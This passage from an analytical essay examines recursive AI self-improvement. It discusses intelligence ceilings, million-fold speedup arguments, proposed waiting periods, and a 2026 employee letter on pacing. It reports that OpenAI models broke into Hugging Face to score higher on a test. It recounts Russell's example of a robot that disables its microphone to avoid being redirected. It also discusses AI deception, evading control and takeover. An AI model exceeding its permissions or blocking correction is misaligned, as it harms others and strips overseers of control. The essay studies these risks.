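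Loss captures only part of how much models improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open reasoning models with the same loss still improved over time, about half as fast as the best open models overall. This estimate may not apply to OpenAI, but if it did, a sevenfold change in the pace of pretraining would produce a much smaller change in the pace of AI progress as a whole.

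Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Past forecasts are not much help either, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Anthropic is still improving its models twice as fast in late 2027, it will be hard to believe that the acceleration was a one-time jump. Outsiders will then also need to know how much computing its experiments used, because a loop that speeds up only when it gets more chips would slow down when the supply of chips does.

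## Does a ceiling make fast self-improvement less dangerous?

A ceiling makes fast self-improvement much less dangerous only if the ceiling is close to human ability. If it is far higher, people could lose control of the machines long before they reach it, and getting to "the same place" sooner leaves less time to prevent this. Hawkins also had other reasons, which don't depend on a ceiling, for thinking intelligent machines are safe, and slow adoption may protect people from some of the effects.

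### A ceiling far above people

The old Wikipedia article that quotes Hawkins follows the quotation with a reply. If the upper limit is much higher than human intelligence, people would hardly be able to tell the result from a singularity. Chalmers reasoned similarly when he argued that human brains are unlikely to be near the limits of physics. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Whether people can steer a machine depends on how its abilities compare with theirs, not on how they compare with the highest possible.
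2. Above some level, people can no longer check the machine's work or stop it.
3. Ability beyond that level makes little difference to people, because they have already lost control.
4. So a ceiling protects people only if it is below that level.

Chess ratings illustrate step 3. Under the standard formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score 99% against them. Another 800 points raises this to 99.99%. Capping ratings at 800 points above the world champion's would therefore barely help the champion, who could still expect to score only about 1% against a player at the cap.

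Step 2 is less certain, because a machine also needs equipment, money and cooperation. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that even small intellectual advantages can be enough. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they conquered. But the conquistadors also had thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic helped them, so they are a poor example of what intelligence alone can do.

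Nobody knows where the level in step 2 lies. But the physical limits are so many doublings above today's machines that they give us no reason to expect a ceiling below that level.

### A year in half a minute

The usual illustration of a high ceiling is Vinge's humanlike mind that runs a million times faster than ours, and so does a year of thinking every 31.6 seconds. If people met for an hour to decide whether to switch it off, it would have 114 years to think during the meeting.

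The figure of a millionfold speedup has more than one basis. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* assumes that brain-like circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles, which takes a microsecond at a billion cycles per second. That is about a million times faster than a brain if a brain takes about a second to have the same thought.

*True sources of disagreement* bases the million-fold speed-up on heat instead. Neurons release about a million times as much heat per operation as the Landauer limit, so a machine at the limit could do a million times as many operations with the same power. But ordinary transistors need about 66 times the limit to be reliable, so for them the same argument supports only about a 15,000-fold speed-up.

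*How smart could a superintelligence get?* estimates a similar speedup over the brain, 10,000 times, for 2025 hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most about a hundred times, and the estimate allows a thousand switches in a row for each firing. At that speed, a subjective year takes 53 minutes. The estimate is based on what the transistors allow, which may be faster than anyone can build. A language model that writes 75 words a second is only about a hundred times as fast as an ordinary typist.

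The example also leaves out everything the mind has to wait for. At a million times human speed, one second feels like 11.6 days. A message from London to New York and back would take about ten subjective hours even at the speed of light. A new chip that spends three months in the factory would arrive after 250,000 subjective years.

If people spend a fifth of a research project's time waiting for experiments, then by Amdahl's law even this mind could finish the project at most five times as fast as they do. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, but thinking faster doesn't by itself reduce the number needed.

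Isolation is a problem too. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, named after a fictional room where a year passes during one day outside, argues that research is a social process. Researchers who can't discuss their work spend time on approaches that don't work or reinvent what another field already knows, and a closed group can fall into groupthink. Many fast minds could talk to one another, but if they were copies of one mind, they would probably share its blind spots.

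These delays matter least in software. A fast mind that needs a change to someone else's program can copy the program and rewrite it instead of waiting for the owner's approval. Breaking into computers is also mostly software work. So the million-fold example exaggerates how quickly a fast mind could build factories much more than how quickly it could do damage online.

### What people lose by arriving sooner

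The accelerating machine from the earlier example, whose twenty doublings each take 80% as long as the last, shows why time before the ceiling matters. Suppose safety researchers need six months to test a machine and correct its faults. The first four doublings take almost three years in total, and each lasts long enough for the researchers to finish. The other sixteen take two years in total. In that time, the machine becomes 65,000 times faster and the researchers complete four rounds of tests.

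AI could also speed up the testing, which would help if people could trust that AI. But some safeguards depend on people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. If a legislature took two years to pass a law and started after the fourth doubling, it would finish at about the time the machine reached its ceiling.

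Acceleration also increases the leader's advantage. If two developers are six months apart and both double their machines' speed every year, the leader's machines are always 1.4 times as fast as the rival's. On the accelerating path, the leader's machines are about a thousand times as fast as the rival's when the leader reaches the ceiling.

If a rival is six months behind the leader, a ceiling helps because the rival reaches it six months later and the lead in speed disappears. Without a ceiling, the leader could keep pulling away. Whether the ceiling helps enough depends on what the leader does in those six months, which could include buying up chips or sabotaging the rival.

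Extra time is also more useful late in the process than early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models can now deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, acceleration shortens the period when research can do the most to reduce that risk.

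Faster progress also has benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, more people will die with every year of delay, so slowing down is justified only if the extra time prevents something worse.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter that makes the case for time without mentioning any ceiling. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives the full text and counts 1,224 signatures. The letter's argument is:

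1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. This creates a real risk that AI's abilities will grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems."
3. Society may therefore need to buy time to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.
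5. So the American government should support an international effort to develop those tools.

The danger in step 2 is a singularity in Vinge's sense, and a distant ceiling doesn't reduce it. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Companies want an outside body that can verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

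The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations had signed by that evening. The letter is good evidence that many senior people are worried, but weak evidence of what most employees think. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman also said that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

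Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the admission that society might need time but objected to the letter's plans for using it. He thinks human security measures will be futile once recursive self-improvement is properly under way, and doesn't see how oversight solves the problem. If he is right, extra time helps only if people use it to find a better solution or decide not to build self-improving machines.

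### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a new law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself, which could grow over time.

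Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long this would delay the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
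| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of very wide ranges.

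The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model makes research r times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of w days delays the next generation by about

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

If a model speeds research up by a quarter, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by 12 days. Ten such generations would add up to 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's figure, which they point out is much less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for.

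A strict waiting period rules out a mathematical singularity, even if physics sets no ceiling. In the equation for hyperbolic growth, the rate of improvement depends on current ability, but a 60-day wait makes it depend on ability 60 days earlier. During any 60-day period, researchers can use only models that existed at its start, so ability can rise only by a finite amount. But each period can still bring more progress than the last, so Vinge's kind of singularity remains possible. Amodei's version of the wait also covers only significantly better models, which leaves room for many small improvements.

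Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. If six more generations each waited the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days, even if research stopped during each wait.

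Lifland finds waiting periods promising but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. A longer waiting period might provide enough time if the research takes one or two years, but ten years would require something much closer to a halt.

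### Hawkins's case that machines need not be dangerous

Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* that intelligent machines are not an existential threat, however quickly they arrive. He compares intelligence to a map, which can help people do good or harm but "has no motivations on its own." Designers would have to add goals deliberately, and he expects them to add safety features too, as carmakers have added automatic brakes. He also thinks a runaway machine would have to accept its first instruction but ignore later ones, and control enough of the world's resources to stop people from intervening, both of which he considers unlikely.

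The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts most of this theory of the brain but not the conclusion. In a review of the book, he agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but argues that a useful machine needs goals. Hawkins recognises this when he says that nobody would want construction robots on Mars to lie in the sun all day. Somebody therefore has to write the part of the machine that judges its plans, and nobody knows how to make that part reflect what people want. For example, a company's machine that judges plans by the share price might learn to hack the stock exchange.

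Byrnes also uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show how a machine could ignore later instructions without anyone designing it to:

1. A robot wants only to fetch coffee, and can predict the results of its plans.
2. It sees its owner coming to tell it to fetch tea instead.
3. If it hears the new instruction, it will stop wanting coffee, and the coffee will never arrive.
4. Judged by its present goal, that is a bad result, so it switches off its microphone.

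A more sensible goal, such as "fetch coffee unless I tell you otherwise", would avoid this. Byrnes replies that engineers don't know how to install such a goal precisely. He claims only that the problem is unsolved, not that disaster is certain. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a discussion on the forum of Hawkins's company, one commenter objected that reward and punishment signals supply the brain's motivation. This objection explains where a goal enters the brain, but not which signals would give a machine the right goals.

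The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins has compared bad computers to bad cars, which people could build but don't. Yet OpenAI's models attacked another company to score higher on a test, without being asked to, which is the kind of unintended behaviour Byrnes describes. Hugging Face, however, detected and contained the attack without OpenAI's help, so the models were far from controlling enough resources to keep people from stopping them. People can stop machines only while the machines are weak enough, and recursive self-improvement would erode that safeguard. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

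### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a new method affects the world only after people turn it into products and organisations learn to use them. These steps have their own speed limits, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. A sudden jump in AI's abilities could therefore have gradual effects, which would give people time to adapt.

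Narayanan and Kapoor also question the assumption that the ceiling is always far above human ability. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast, so even a far more intelligent system would forecast only slightly better. This is a better argument from limits than Hawkins's, because it puts the ceiling close to human ability. But it applies to particular tasks, and designing software is probably not one of them.

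Their argument about adoption is convincing for hospitals, courts and most of the economy. It is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish training it. Recursive self-improvement doesn't require anyone else to adopt the model. The models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had never intended to release.
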